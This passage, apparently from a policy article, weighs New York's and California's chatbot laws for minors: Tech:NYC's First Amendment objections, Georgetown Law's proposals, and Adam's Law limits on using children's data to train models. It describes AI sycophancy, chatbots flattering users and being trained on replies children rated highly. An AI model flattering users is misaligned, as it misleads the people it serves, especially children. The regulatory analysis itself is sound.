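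Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls New York's law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and that the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. The warning about tutoring tools is plausible because the law's exemptions are narrow. The constitutional concern is also serious, because bans on opinions and flattery depend on what the chatbot says, and US courts usually examine such rules closely.

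Some measures target the incentive for sycophancy. Georgetown Law proposed separating revenue decisions from safety decisions and ending the monetization of minors' data, including for AI training. Adam's Law partly restricts that monetization by limiting the use of children's personal information to purposes such as providing the service and protecting safety. If this limit stops an operator from training its next model on replies that children rated highly, it removes one source of sycophancy without anyone having to define flattery. The operator could argue that ratings stripped of identifying details aren't personal information, so the effect may depend on how California's attorney general interprets the clause.
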